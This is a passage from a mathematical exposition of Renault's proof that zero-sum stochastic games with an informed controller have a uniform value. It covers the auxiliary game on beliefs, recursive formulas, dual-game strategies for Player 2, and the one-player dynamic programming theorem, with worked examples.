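In most games, Player 2 cannot infer the belief from the actions in this way. Renault notes that one cannot in general turn an optimal strategy for a Player 2 who sees the beliefs into one for the real game. Even with the same payoffs, Player 2 may need a longer memory if chance alone switches the state and does so rarely. For some such games, Bressaud and Quas construct an optimal strategy for Player 2 that uses all of Player 1's actions since the last one that would have disclosed the state.

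Instead of the belief, Player 2 can track the regret, a list of numbers with one entry for each state. The entry for a state is minus the total that Player 2's strategy may still concede if that is the true state. Player 2 can calculate it from Player 1's past actions and Player 2's own strategy, without knowing how Player 1 chooses. Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, use the regret in games with a fixed state. Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017), in *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, extend this to finite games in which the informed player also controls the state. Li and colleagues prove that Player 2 has an optimal strategy that depends only on the regret and the stage number.

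In Renault's example, the scores in the table contain the same information as the regret when many stages remain. After T, Player 1 can still collect one point more if the state is k2 than if it is k1. After B, the two amounts are about equal. Player 2 can accept the difference after T because Player 1 cannot choose to be in k2. The only way to reach k2 with T as the last action is to play T in k2, which gives a payoff of 0, and the next state is then k2 with probability only 1/2.

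## How is the game reduced to a game about beliefs?

In the example, it was enough to follow the probability that Player 2 gave to k1, because the payoffs, the later beliefs and Player 1's best actions all depended on it. Renault starts the proof of the general theorem in the same way, by replacing the original game with an auxiliary game whose state is Player 2's belief. Both players see this belief, so nobody has private information. But Player 2 also sees the lottery that Player 1 uses in each possible state of the original game, which a real opponent would not reveal. The proof therefore has to show that this extra knowledge does not change the value of any finite game, and that Player 1 can use strategies from the auxiliary game in the original one.

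### The auxiliary game

Assume HA′ and HB′. The states of the auxiliary game are the beliefs p on K, which form the set X = Δ(K). An action of Player 1 is a list a that contains one mixed action a^k for each state k, so Player 1's action set is Δ(I)^K. An action of Player 2 is a mixed action b, so Player 2's action set is Δ(J). The payoff is the amount that Player 1 expects when the state has law p:

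g(p, a, b) = Σ_{k,i,j} p^k a^k(i) b(j) g(k, i, j).

After each stage both players see a and b, and chance draws the next belief. Let d stand for Player 2's signal in the original game, since b now stands for a mixed action. The next state is k′ and the signal is d with probability

P(k′, d) = Σ_{k,i} p^k a^k(i) Q̄(k, i)(k′, d).

Summing P(k′, d) over k′ gives the probability P(d) of the signal d, and dividing P(k′, d) by P(d) gives Player 2's belief p_d after that signal. The law of the next belief, l(p, a), is the lottery that yields p_d with probability P(d). It does not depend on b because, under HB′, Player 2's action does not affect Q̄.

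In the earlier example with a high and a low state, the belief moves from 1/3 to 7/12 after T and to 11/36 after the other action. So l(p, a) yields 7/12 with probability 2/5 and 11/36 with probability 3/5.

The players use pure strategies in the auxiliary game, since a single action there already stands for a lottery in the original game.

### A recursive formula for the finite values

Let θ be a list of weights θ_1, θ_2, … that add up to 1, only finitely many of them positive. Let v_θ(p) be the value of the original game when stage t has weight θ_t and the first state has law p. Equal weights on the first n stages give v_n, and equal weights on stages m + 1 to m + n give v_{m,n}. If one deletes the first stage and divides the other weights by 1 − θ_1, the result is a new list θ⁺ for the rest of the game. Finally, for a function f of the belief and a lottery u over beliefs, write f(u) for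 the average of f under u. Renault's recursive formula is

v_θ(p) = max_a min_b [θ_1 g(p, a, b) + (1 − θ_1) v_{θ⁺}(l(p, a))].

For the two families of values in the theorem it becomes

n v_n(p) = max_a min_b [g(p, a, b) + (n − 1) v_{n−1}(l(p, a))] and v_{m,n}(p) = max_a v_{m−1,n}(l(p, a)).

In an unpaid stage, Player 1 chooses a only for its effect on the belief, and Player 2's action has no effect at all.

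In the two-state example, the formula gives every v_n. There p2, the probability of k2, never exceeds 1/2, and v_1(p) = p2. With two stages left, Player 1 also cares about the average of p2 at the next stage. The next state is k2 with probability 1/2 unless Player 1 plays T in k1, so this average is (1 − p1a1)/2, and

2v_2(p) = max_a [min(p1a1, p2(1 − a2)) + (1 − p1a1)/2] = (1 + p2)/2.

At the initial belief v_2 is therefore 3/8. Repeating the step gives

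v_n = 1/3 + (1/n)(1/9 + (−1/2)^(n−1)/18),

that is, 1/2, 3/8, 3/8, 23/64 and so on, with an excess over 1/3 of about 1/(9n). Preparation matters at other beliefs. If Player 2 is certain of k1, then v_1 = 0, but v_{1,1} = 1/2, because Player 1 can play B in the unpaid stage and so bring the belief back to 1/2.

To prove the formula, suppose first that Player 1 plays a at the first stage. The expected payoff of that stage is at least the minimum of g(p, a, b) over b. Player 2's next belief has law l(p, a), and Player 1 can compute this belief and then play an optimal strategy for it and the weights θ⁺. So for every a, Player 1 can guarantee the minimum over b of the bracketed expression.

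For the opposite inequality, by the minmax theorem, it is enough to find a good reply to each strategy σ of Player 1. Given σ, Player 2 knows the first action a, chooses b to minimise g(p, a, b), computes the next belief and continues with a strategy that is optimal for that belief. Player 1 still remembers the first state and the first action, which Player 2 may not know, but this does not help Player 1, because later payoffs and transitions depend on the past only through the current state, which Player 1 knows anyway. Player 1 therefore gets no more than the bracket.

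### Why the values are concave and change slowly

The formula averages v_{θ⁺} over lotteries, so the proof needs to control how these functions vary with the belief. Fix a strategy τ of Player 2, and let c^k(τ) be the most that Player 1 can get against τ if the first state is k. Player 1 knows the first state and can use a different best reply in each case, so τ concedes Σ_k p^k c^k(τ) when the initial belief is p. Hence

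v_θ(p) = min_τ Σ_k p^k c^k(τ).

For each τ, the sum is linear in p, so the minimum over τ is concave in p. Since the numbers c^k(τ) lie in [0, 1], changing the belief from p to q changes each sum, and therefore the minimum, by at most ‖p − q‖. The minimum is thus 1-Lipschitz in p for every θ, however long the game.

In the two-stage version of the example, Player 2 can play L with probability 3/4 at the first stage, and R at the second stage if Player 1 played T. From k1, Player 1 can get 3/4 by playing T, then nothing at the second stage. From k2, Player 1 can get 1/4 by playing B, then 1/2 on average at the second stage. No other reply gives Player 1 more, so this strategy limits Player 1's total to 3/4 in either state, which equals 2v_2 at the initial belief.

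Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Venel (2013) prove concavity in a more general model by letting a coin that Player 1 sees choose between two initial laws. If Player 2 also sees the coin, the value is the average of the two separate values. Hiding the coin from Player 2 leaves Player 2 with fewer strategies, so the value is at least as high as this average.

### Comparing lotteries over beliefs

Player 1 chooses among lotteries l(p, a), and two ways of comparing them run through the proof. The order introduced by the mathematician Gustave Choquet ranks lotteries by how much they reveal. Write u ⪰ u′ if f(u) ≥ f(u′) for every continuous concave function f. Equivalently, one can obtain u′ from u by drawing a belief from u and then splitting it further, into points that average to it. (Choquet wrote the order the other way round. Renault reverses it so that the better lottery for Player 1 is the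 higher one.)

With two states, three possible lotteries over the probability p of state 1 are staying at 1/2, moving to 1/4 or 3/4 with equal odds, and moving to 0 or 1 with equal odds. Each reveals more than the one before, and the average of p(1 − p) falls from 1/4 to 3/16 to 0. Since every v_θ is concave, Player 1 is never worse off with the less revealing of two comparable lotteries.

Some lotteries are not comparable. For example, one lottery may yield the beliefs 1/4 and 3/4 with equal probability, while another yields 1/2 with probability 3/4, and 0 or 1 with probability 1/8 each. Player 1 would prefer the second lottery in a game where only beliefs near 1/2 are valuable, and the first in a game where only near-certain beliefs are harmful.

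The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two lotteries are. It is the largest difference |f(u) − f(u′)| over all 1-Lipschitz functions f. Gensbittel and colleagues also use an equivalent definition, in which the weight that u places on X is rearranged until it matches u′. Each unit of weight moved from p to q adds ‖p − q‖ to a total, and the distance is the smallest total possible. For example, let u put the probability of state 1 at 1/2 for sure, and let u′ put it at 0.49 or 0.51 with equal odds. No belief has positive probability under both lotteries, yet their distance is 0.02.

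With this distance, f is 1-Lipschitz in the belief exactly when its average f(u) is 1-Lipschitz in the lottery u, so the bound on v_θ carries over unchanged from beliefs to lotteries.

### The seven conditions

Renault proves that a uniform value exists in every stochastic game with publicly observed states and actions that satisfies seven conditions, H1 to H7, which do not involve K. He then checks that the auxiliary game satisfies them.

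| | Condition | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| **H1** | The law l(p, a) of the next state does not depend on b. | Player 2 can treat each stage's payoff separately. |
| **H2** | X is a compact convex subset of a normed space. | One can average states, and a finite list of states comes close to all of them. |
| **H3** | Both action sets are convex and compact. | Together with H4, the one-stage game has a value. |
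| **H4** | g is concave in a and convex in b, with mild continuity. | As for H3. |
| **H5** | Some family of 1-Lipschitz functions contains v_1, and the recursive formula never leads out of it. | Every value function is 1-Lipschitz. |
| **H6** | l(p, a) is continuous in a, and concave in a for the Choquet order. | The minmax theorem still applies when the future counts. |
| **H7** | Player 1 can combine actions for several beliefs into one action for their average (splitting). | The values are concave, and less revealed is better for Player 1. |

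H1 follows from HB′, and H2 to H4 hold because K, I and J are finite and g(p, a, b) is linear in a and in b.

Concavity in H6 means that mixing two actions reveals no more than choosing one of them by a public coin toss. Suppose both states have probability 1/2, and one action plays T in state 1 and B in state 2, while the other does the reverse. Each action reveals the state completely, but an equal mixture of the two makes T and B equally likely in both states, so it reveals nothing. In general, Player 2 learns no more without seeing the coin than with seeing it, and Renault's proof turns this into an inequality for every concave f.

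H7 extends the splitting lemma to actions. Let p be the average of beliefs p_s with weights λ_s, and choose an action a_s for each of them. Then there must be one action a at p with

l(p, a) ⪰ Σ_s λ_s l(p_s, a_s) and min_b g(p, a, b) ≥ Σ_s λ_s min_b g(p_s, a_s, b).

When the belief is p = Σ_s λ_s p_s, Player 1 can draw s with probability λ_s p_s^k/p^k in state k and then play a_s^k. The next state and signal then have the same joint law as if chance had first drawn the belief p_s with probability λ_s and Player 1 had then played a_s. But Player 2 does not see s, so Player 2 knows less than if the draw were public and must choose one b for all s.

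The hiding game shows how much this can matter. The minimum payoff is 0 if Player 2 is certain of state 1 and Player 1 plays T, or if Player 2 is certain of state 2 and Player 1 plays B. At belief 1/2, the combined action plays T in state 1 and B in state 2, and it earns 1/2 against either column. The direct argument above already proves that v_θ is concave. H7 adds that a single action is at least as good for both the current payoff and the future, and Player 1's half of the proof needs this.

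H5 is the delicate condition. Renault notes that the step from a joint law of state and signal to a lottery over beliefs can increase distances, which makes it harder to show that nearby beliefs lead to equally near lotteries after one stage. Let two states be equally likely, and compare a report that is always correct with one that is wrong one time in five in state 1. The two joint laws of state and report are 1/5 apart. The first report moves the probability assigned to state 1 to 0 or 1 with equal odds. The second moves it to 1 with probability 2/5 and to 1/6 with probability 3/5. These two lotteries are 1/3 apart.

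If such an increase happened at every stage, the bound could become useless in a long game. Renault avoids this by going back to the original game. He takes the family in H5 to be all the functions v_θ, which the direct argument has already shown to be 1-Lipschitz. The recursive formula turns each of them into another v_θ.

Gensbittel and colleagues point out that the proof works under weaker assumptions than those listed. X need only be relatively compact, Player 1's action set need not be compact, and g and l need not be continuous in a. They need these weaker assumptions because Player 1's action set in their own auxiliary game is not compact.

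The two games now have the same finite values. In the auxiliary game, the players face the bracket of the recursive formula at each stage. It is linear in b, and by H4, H6 and the concavity of the values it is concave in a. Sion's theorem, an extension of the minmax theorem to functions of this kind, then shows that

max_a min_b [ … ] = min_b max_a [ … ].

So each player can secure the value of the bracketed expression at every stage without knowing the other's choice, and the values of the auxiliary game satisfy the same recursive formula as those of the original. Since the two games also have the same v_1, their values agree for every θ by induction.

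### What each player can carry back

Equal finite values do not by themselves give either player a strategy for the original game, but Player 1 can guarantee in the original game whatever Player 1 can guarantee in the auxiliary game with Markov strategies. Such a strategy assigns an action a to each stage and belief. In the original game, Player 1 plays a^k in the true state k, deduces Player 2's signal from Player 1's own, and computes the next belief from a and that signal. By HB′, Player 2's own past actions contain no further information about the state. So given everything Player 2 has seen, the state at stage t has law p_t, and the expected payoff is at least the minimum of g(p_t, a, b) over b.

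Player 2 has no such method, since computing the belief requires knowing a. Player 2 can do badly by guessing a. In the hiding game where the state is fixed and both states are equally likely, suppose Player 2 assumes that Player 1 opens with T in state 1 and B in state 2, then plays each action with probability 1/2. After an opening T, Player 2 is certain of state 1 and always plays R. After an opening B, Player 2 always plays L. Player 1 can instead open with B in state 1 and T in state 2, then switch to the other action forever. This earns Player 1 a payoff of 1 at every stage after the first, although the uniform value is 1/4.

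Player 2 still has an optimal strategy for each finite game, by the minmax theorem. For finite games in which both players see all actions, one can compute it with the dual game, which Li and Shamma credit to De Meyer. In the dual game, Player 1 chooses the first state instead of chance, and receives a bonus α^k for choosing k. Let V_n = n v_n be the value of the original game in total payoffs and h_n(α) the value of the dual game. Li and colleagues prove that

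V_n(p) = min_α [h_n(α) − Σ_k α^k p^k],

and that for a minimising α, any strategy that is optimal for Player 2 in the dual game is also optimal in the original one. The dual game has its own recursive formula:

h_n(α) = min over b and (β_i) of max over (k, i) of [α^k + g(k, i, b) − Σ_{k′} Q_i(k, k′) β_i^{k′} + h_{n−1}(β_i)].

Here g(k, i, b) is the expected payoff of action i in state k against b, Q_i(k, k′) is the probability that action i moves the state from k to k′, and h_0(β) is the largest entry of β. Player 2 chooses b and, for each action i that Player 1 might take, the list of bonuses β_i that the rest of the game will start with. The maximum is taken over every state and action, so Player 2 does not have to assume anything about Player 1's strategy.

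These bonuses are the regrets from the previous section. In the two-stage example they start at −3/4 in both states, because Player 2's strategy concedes a total of 3/4 in each. After Player 1 plays T, they become 0 in k1 and −1 in k2, since Player 2 then plays R and can lose a point only if the state is k2.

### Player 2's guarantee

Player 2's half of the theorem needs only the existence of optimal strategies in finite games, not the dual game. Player 2 again plays separately in blocks of n stages. Renault proves a lemma showing that Player 2's play in earlier blocks does not weaken what Player 2 can guarantee in later ones. Whatever strategy Player 2 uses in the first m stages, Player 2 can choose how to play the next n so that the expected average payoff over those n stages is at most v_{m,n}, whatever Player 1 does.

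To prove this, consider the game in which Player 2 must play the first m stages as decided and only the next n stages count. This game is finite, so it has a value, and by the minmax theorem we can again assume that Player 2 knows Player 1's strategy σ and can therefore compute all the beliefs. By the recursive formula for unpaid stages, v_{r−1,n}(l(p, a)) ≤ v_{r,n}(p) for every a, and by H1 this holds whatever Player 2 plays. Player 1 may react to Player 2's early actions, but only by choosing among lotteries that were already available.

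After the m unpaid stages, the average of v_n over the possible beliefs is at most v_{m,n}. Player 2 then replies to σ so that the payoff from there on is at most v_n at the belief reached. The value of the restricted game is therefore at most v_{m,n}, and an optimal strategy of Player 2 in that game is the required continuation, which does not depend on σ.

Player 2 now builds a strategy one block at a time. The first block is optimal for the n-stage game. Given the first block, the lemma with m = n provides the second. Given the first two, the lemma with m = 2n provides the third, and so on. Let S_n be the supremum of v_{m,n} over all m. Player 1's expected average is at most S_n in every block. An unfinished last block has fewer than n stages, each paying at most 1, so over N stages the expected average is at most

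S_n + n/N.

For each ε, Player 2 chooses n so that S_n is within ε of the infimum v* = inf_n S_n = inf_n sup_m v_{m,n}, and so guarantees v*. Therefore

maxmin ≤ liminf v_n ≤ limsup v_n ≤ minmax ≤ v*,

and the theorem will follow if Player 1 can guarantee v* too.

In the two-state example, Player 1 can keep the belief at 1/2 by playing B throughout the stages whose payoffs don't count, and no other belief is better, so S_n = v_n. Blocks of one stage limit Player 1's payoff to 1/2, blocks of two stages to 3/8, and blocks of ten stages to about 0.344.

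### One strategy for every ε

With a fixed block length, Player 2 may always concede a little more than v*. To remove this error, Player 2 can let the blocks grow. But v* is an infimum, and the proof has to rule out that long blocks do worse than short ones. Suppose one cuts n stages into pieces of k stages, with at most k − 1 stages left over. By the lemma, Player 2 can hold the average of every complete piece to S_k, so

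S_n ≤ S_k + (k − 1)/n.

For any k, the last term vanishes as n grows. So S_n converges to v*, and all sufficiently long blocks are nearly as good as the best ones.

Renault's *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* uses a sharper bound from Renault (2009). It replaces S_k with W_k, the supremum over all m of w_{m,k}, which is the value when Player 1's payoff is the lowest of the averages over the first 1, 2, …, k stages after stage m. In the proof, Player 1 uses any Markov strategy in the auxiliary game, and Player 2 minimises the payoff of each stage. From any stage on, at least one of the averages over the next 1, 2, …, k stages is at most W_k, because otherwise Player 1 would secure more than the supremum. The proof cuts the game where that average ends and repeats the argument from there. The complete pieces average at most W_k, and fewer than k stages are left over, so S_n ≤ W_k + (k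 − 1)/n. Since W_k ≤ S_k, both sequences have the same infimum v*. The long-run formula is therefore the same whether Player 1's payoff is the lowest average or the last one.

Now let the i-th block have i stages, and let Player 2 use the lemma to play each block optimally, given the earlier ones. The first M blocks contain M(M + 1)/2 stages, and block i pays at most iS_i in total, which is at most iS_k + k − 1 for every k. The unfinished block has at most M stages. So the expected average is at most

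S_k + 2k/(M + 1).

The number k appears only in this calculation, not in the strategy. For any ε, we can choose k large enough that S_k ≤ v* + ε/2, and the second term then falls below ε/2 once M is large. The same strategy therefore works for every ε, so it is optimal for Player 2.

In the two-state example, the growing-block strategy concedes about 1/9 of a point more in each block than it would at exactly 1/3 per stage. After 1,413 blocks, or 998,991 stages, the excess totals about 157 points, or 0.00016 per stage. The strategy tailored to this example concedes far less, but growing blocks work in every game that satisfies HA′ and HB′.

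## Why can the informed player secure the limit value without knowing when play ends?

For any ε > 0, Player 2 can hold Player 1 to at most v* + ε in every long enough game, where v* = inf_n sup_m v_{m,n}. To complete the proof, Renault needs a single strategy that guarantees Player 1 nearly v* in every long enough game. He reduces the game to a decision problem for Player 1 alone, then applies a theorem about such problems from his paper *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming*.

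### Removing Player 2

Suppose Player 1 uses a Markov strategy in the auxiliary game. Player 2's action affects only the current payoff, so Player 2's best reply in a game of any length is to choose the b that minimises g(p, a, b) at every stage. Let g(p, a) be this minimum. Player 1's payoffs then depend only on Player 1's choices and chance.

Renault removes chance as well, by following the lottery over beliefs instead of the belief that chance draws. A position in the new problem is a pair (u, y), where u is a lottery over finitely many beliefs and y is the payoff just earned. Since Δ_f(X) is the set of all such lotteries, the set of positions is Δ_f(X) × [0, 1]. Player 1 chooses an action a(p) for every belief p that has positive probability under u, and the position becomes

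(Σ_p u(p) l(p, a(p)), Σ_p u(p) g(p, a(p))).

Each Markov strategy produces one path through these positions, and every path comes from a Markov strategy.

In the two-state example with value 1/3, Player 1 starts from the lottery that puts all its weight on the belief 1/2. Under the optimal strategy, the weight on 1/2 runs through 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and so on towards 2/3. The payoff at each stage is half that weight, so the payoffs are 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, tending to 1/3. Their averages are 1/2, 3/8, 3/8, 23/64, …, which are the values v_n, so the same path is optimal here for every length of play.

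### A limit value that no single path reaches

In most problems no path is best for every length, and sometimes no path is nearly best for all large lengths. In the savings problem described earlier, the n-stage values converge to 1/2, yet every path has a long-run average payoff of 0. Renault (2018), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, presents such a problem as a tree, following Dov Monderer and Sorin, and Ehud Lehrer and Monderer. The root has infinitely many branches, and branch n gives a payoff of 0 for n stages, then 1 for n stages, then 0 forever.

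The same thing can happen when all the positions lie close together. In an example that Renault adapts from Lehrer and Sorin, the player acts only once, choosing a speed y between 0 and 1. A point then starts at the left edge of a unit square and moves right by y per stage until it reaches the right edge. The payoff is 1 while the point is in the middle third, 0 in the first or last quarter, and changes continuously in between.

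If the game lasts 101 stages, the player can choose the speed 1/150. The point is then in the middle third from stage 51 to stage 101, so the average payoff is at least 51/101. For every length n, some speed gives an average of at least 1/2, so v_n is at least 1/2. But at speed 1/150 the payoff is 0 from stage 114 onwards. At most 75 stages have a positive payoff, so the average over 10,000 stages is at most 0.0075. At any other positive speed the payoff also eventually becomes 0 and stays there, and at speed 0 the point never leaves the left edge, where the payoff is 0. The problem has a limit value of at least 1/2, but a player who doesn't know the length can guarantee only 0.

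In both problems, v_n converges at every position but not uniformly. For example, at the start of a very slow journey, v_n is at least 1/2 for some very large n, although the long-run value there is 0. Mertens asked in 1987 whether uniform convergence of v_n guarantees a uniform value. Monderer and Sorin (1993) and Lehrer and Monderer (1994) constructed problems in which v_n converges uniformly but no uniform value exists.

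Sorin, Venel and Vigeral (2010) proved in *Asymptotic Properties of Optimal Trajectories in Dynamic Programming* that if the values converge uniformly, a good plan must earn at a steady rate. If n is large and a plan is optimal up to ε for n stages, then for every fraction t, its total payoff over the first tn stages is within 3εn of tn times the limit value.

But when n is large, an error of 3εn allows a long bad start. Suppose every plan for n stages opens with √n stages of zero payoff, which lowers the average payoff by at most 1/√n. A player who finishes a plan for 100 stages and then begins one for a million gets nothing for the next 1,000 stages, after which the average over all 1,100 stages is at most 90/1,100, or about 0.08. A player can safely move on to longer plans only if each opening run of zeros is short compared with the play before it.

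### Measuring the worst average

Renault therefore works with the numbers w_{m,n} from the previous section. After the m unpaid stages, an adversary in effect chooses how many stages t, from 1 to n, to average over. A path that earns w under this rule has an average of at least w over stages m + 1 to m + t for every t up to n, whereas v_{m,n} only measures the average at t = n. Since payoffs are never negative, the average over all m + t stages is at least w·t/(m + t). With m = 50 and w = 0.4, for instance, it is at least 0.36 at stage 500 and at every later stage up to 50 + n.

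In the savings problem with m fixed, w_{m,n} is at most m/n, so it tends to 0 as n grows, although v_{m,n} stays near 1/2 or above. If the player has not started to draw on the savings by stage m + 1, the worst average is 0. If the player has started, they saved for at most m stages and can collect at most m points after stage m, so the worst average is at most m/n.

In the two-state example, by contrast, leaving one stage's payoff uncounted is enough for every n. If Player 2 is certain that the state is k1, w_{0,n} is 0 because the first-stage payoff is 0, but w_{1,n} is always above 1/3.

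### The theorem on one-player problems

Renault's theorem has two conditions.

- The set of positions is precompact. This means that for every ε there is a finite list of positions such that every position is within ε of one on the list.
- The functions w_{m,n} are uniformly equicontinuous. This means that for every ε there is a δ such that, if two positions are within δ of each other, w_{m,n} differs by at most ε between them, with the same δ for all m and n.

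If both hold, the problem has a uniform value from every position, v_n converges to it uniformly, and it is equal to

inf_n sup_m w_{m,n} = sup_m inf_n w_{m,n} = inf_n sup_m v_{m,n} = sup_m inf_n v_{m,n}.

Every problem with finitely many positions satisfies both conditions. The moving-point problem satisfies only the first. At speed 1/300, the point is in the middle third from the 101st to the 200th step, so w_{100,100} = 1 at the start. At speed 0, w_{100,100} = 0, and the two starting positions are only 1/300 apart. Slower speeds give the same jump from 0 to 1 over smaller distances, so no δ works for all m and n.

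Renault also proves that the values v_n converge uniformly if and only if, for every ε > 0, some finite set of them has a member within ε of each v_n. The counterexamples to Mertens's question show that this condition does not guarantee a uniform value, which is why the main theorem needs the stronger condition on w_{m,n}. *Recursive games* (2015) proves that the condition on the v_n does imply a uniform value in recursive games, where the payoff is 0 until play reaches an absorbing state, even with two players.

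The conditions of Renault's theorem are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the player has no choices and the payoffs come in blocks of k ones followed by k zeros, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the average payoff tends to 1/2, which is therefore the uniform value. But for every n, some block contains n ones in a row, so inf_n sup_m v_{m,n} = 1. The theorem's formula therefore gives 1 instead of 1/2, and its conditions do not hold in this example.

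### Joining good stretches

Assume that every w_{m,n} is 1-Lipschitz, which holds in Player 1's problem. Let v*(z) = inf_n sup_m w_{m,n}(z), the number that the player should be able to guarantee from position z.

For every n, some waiting time m makes w_{m,n}(z) at least v*(z) − ε, but this m could grow with n, as it does in the savings problem. Precompactness prevents this because every position the player can reach from z is within ε of one on a finite list, and the player can reach every position on the list within some fixed number M of stages. If the best plan for n reaches a good position only after a long wait, the player can go to a nearby position on the list instead, which takes at most M stages and loses only about ε.

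So for every n some m ≤ M is good enough. Since there are finitely many such m, one of them is good enough for infinitely many n. Raising n gives the adversary more moments to choose from, so w_{m,n} never increases with n. This m is therefore good enough for every n. Hence sup_m inf_n w_{m,n} equals inf_n sup_m w_{m,n}, and v_n converges to v*.

The waiting time no longer depends on n, but the path after it still may. To get one infinite path, Renault joins finite stretches. Each must keep the average payoff high throughout and end at a position from which the player can continue almost as well. To find such a stretch, the player takes a path that is good for 2n stages after the waiting time and follows it only through the first n of them. Suppose v* = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, and the running averages of this path stay at 0.48 or above. If n is large, no path can average more than 0.51 over the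 first n of these stages, so the other n average at least 0.45. From the position reached after the first n, the player can therefore average at least 0.45 over n stages, and v* there is at least 0.44.

The player now fixes a small α and chooses the stretches so that the i-th lowers v* by at most α/2^i, which adds up to at most α over the whole path. The wait before stretch i is at most M_i stages, where M_i depends on α and i but not on the current position or on the length of the stretch. So the player can make each stretch long enough that the next wait is at most a fraction α of it. With α = 0.01 and M_2 = 1,000, for example, the first stretch lasts at least 100,000 stages. In the long run the average never falls noticeably below

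(v* − α)/(1 + α),

which is about 0.485 if v* = 0.5. Since α can be as small as one likes, the player guarantees v*.

### Why Player 1's problem satisfies the conditions

The first condition holds because K is finite. One can place a finite grid on the set of beliefs, move each belief in a lottery to the nearest grid point and round the weights, which changes the lottery only slightly in the Wasserstein distance.

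Renault establishes the second condition by working with the values directly, because passing from signals to beliefs can increase the distance between positions, as in the earlier example where 1/5 became 1/3. He proves that the condition would hold if nearby positions always led to equally near ones. He already knows that v_θ, the value of the game with stage weights θ, is 1-Lipschitz for every θ. But w_{m,n} requires one strategy to do well at n different moments, and a strategy that is best for one moment may be poor for another.

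Suppose that the adversary, instead of picking the moment t, commits to a lottery over the moments 1 to n, which Player 1 knows. This is an ordinary game with weighted stages. For example, if n = 2 and the lottery chooses t = 1 with probability 1/3 and t = 2 with probability 2/3, then stage m + 1 has weight 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 and stage m + 2 has weight 1/3. The value of every such game is 1-Lipschitz. If it makes no difference whether Player 1 or the adversary commits first, then w_{m,n} is the minimum of these values over all the adversary's lotteries, so it is 1-Lipschitz too.

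By Ky Fan's 1953 minmax theorem, the order makes no difference if Player 1 can average strategies. This means that for any two Markov strategies σ′ and σ″ and any weight λ, some Markov strategy must earn, at every stage, at least λ times the payoff of σ′ plus (1 − λ) times the payoff of σ″. Player 1 cannot just choose between σ′ and σ″ at random, because a Markov strategy in the auxiliary game assigns a single action to each stage and belief.

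But that action is itself a list of lotteries, which Player 1 can mix. At the first stage, Player 1 plays λ times the action of σ′ plus (1 − λ) times the action of σ″. By H4, the payoff is at least the average of the two payoffs. By H6, the new lottery over beliefs reveals no more than the average of the lotteries that σ′ and σ″ would produce. By H7, a less revealing lottery lets Player 1 do at least as well at every later stage as a more revealing one. Repeating the argument stage by stage gives the required strategy.

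For example, let σ′ and σ″ open with the two opposite actions from the example for H6. Each action reveals the state, but their equal mixture reveals nothing. In the hiding game with a fixed state and equal odds, σ′ earns 1/2 at the first stage against a best reply, σ″ earns 0, and both earn nothing afterwards. Their average payoff is 1/4 at the first stage and 0 at every later one. With the mixture, Player 1 also earns 1/4 at the first stage but can keep earning it at every later stage.

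Both conditions therefore hold, and the theorem gives Player 1 a path that earns v*, up to any ε, in every long enough problem. The path comes from a Markov strategy, which Player 1 can carry back to the original game. Hence v* ≤ maxmin, which closes the chain from the previous section:

v* ≤ maxmin ≤ liminf v_n ≤ limsup v_n ≤ minmax ≤ v*.

All these numbers are equal, so the game has a uniform value, and it is v*.

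Sorin and colleagues point out that games in which Player 1 controls the transitions reduce to one-player problems in this way, so their result on steady payoffs applies too. If Player 1's strategy is nearly optimal for a long game and Player 2 replies as well as possible at each stage, Player 1 has earned about half of the total payoff by the middle of the game.

### Nearly optimal and exactly optimal strategies

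The proof gives Player 1 a different strategy for each ε. Player 2 can use a single strategy for every ε, played in blocks of growing length, because early errors do not affect later blocks. This argument does not carry over to Player 1, whose early choices move the position and so affect later play. In the joined path, the first stretch may lower v* by α/2, and Player 1 may never recover this loss.

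Some one-player problems that satisfy the theorem's conditions have no exactly optimal strategy. In an example that Renault adapts from Sorin, the player starts at a point a, where the payoff is 0. The player wants to reach b, where the payoff is 1 forever, and avoid c, where it is −1 forever. At each stage at a, the player chooses a number x between 0 and 1/2, then moves to b with probability x, moves to c with probability x², and otherwise stays at a.

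If the player always chooses the same positive x, the long-run payoff is (1 − x)/(1 + x), or about 0.98 for x = 0.01. Smaller values of x bring the payoff arbitrarily close to 1, so the uniform value is 1. The player cannot secure exactly 1, because any positive x carries some risk of ending at c, and always choosing 0 keeps the state at a, where the payoff is 0.

The player in this example has infinitely many actions, so the example does not show that Player 1 can lack an optimal strategy in a game with an informed controller. If a lone player sees the state, and there are finitely many states and actions, some fixed rule is optimal for all small λ. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, attributes this result to Blackwell. But finite games with an informed controller lead to a one-player problem with infinitely many positions, so Blackwell's result does not show that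 Player 1 always has an optimal strategy in them.

A strategy that is optimal in the sense used here is not necessarily the best one for every finite game. In one of the tutorial's examples, the best plan for a long finite problem is to alternate between two states and leave them three or four stages before the end. No single strategy leaves at the right time for every length, but alternating forever achieves the uniform value in the long run.

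Player 1 has an optimal strategy in the games of Aumann and Maschler and in those of Rosenberg and colleagues. In the 2011 paper, Renault adds two more cases. Neyman proved in 2008 that Player 1 has an optimal strategy in Markov chain games with a hidden state. Filar proved in 1981, as did Parthasarathy and Raghavan, that both players have optimal strategies depending only on the current state in games with finitely many states that both players see and only Player 1 controls. Renault thought that Player 1 might well have an optimal strategy in every game with an informed controller, but left the question open.

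Renault proves the stronger result that whenever a one-player problem has a uniform value, the player has a nearly optimal path on which the next position depends only on the current one. If a nearly optimal path returns to a position and the average payoff over that loop is good, the player can repeat the loop forever. If no loop has a good average payoff, the player can cut out every loop without lowering the long-run average.

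Renault also uses his theorem to prove that a uniform value exists for a lone decision maker who receives only signals about the state, when there are finitely many states. He lets the decision maker randomise in order to average strategies, and he left open whether this was necessary. Venel and Ziliotto showed in *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) that, for every ε, the decision maker has an ε-optimal strategy that does not randomise. Their strategies also secure the value, up to ε, when the payoff is the expected lower limit of the average payoff along each course of play. These results do not answer Renault's question about exactly optimal strategies.

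## How much information does the controlling player need?

Under Renault's assumption HA′, Player 1 can deduce both the current state and whatever Player 2 has just learned. These requirements are separate, because a player can know every payoff without knowing what the opponent believes, or know what the opponent believes without being sure of the state. The uniform value can fail to exist for lack of information only in the first case.

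### Knowing the state but not the opponent's belief

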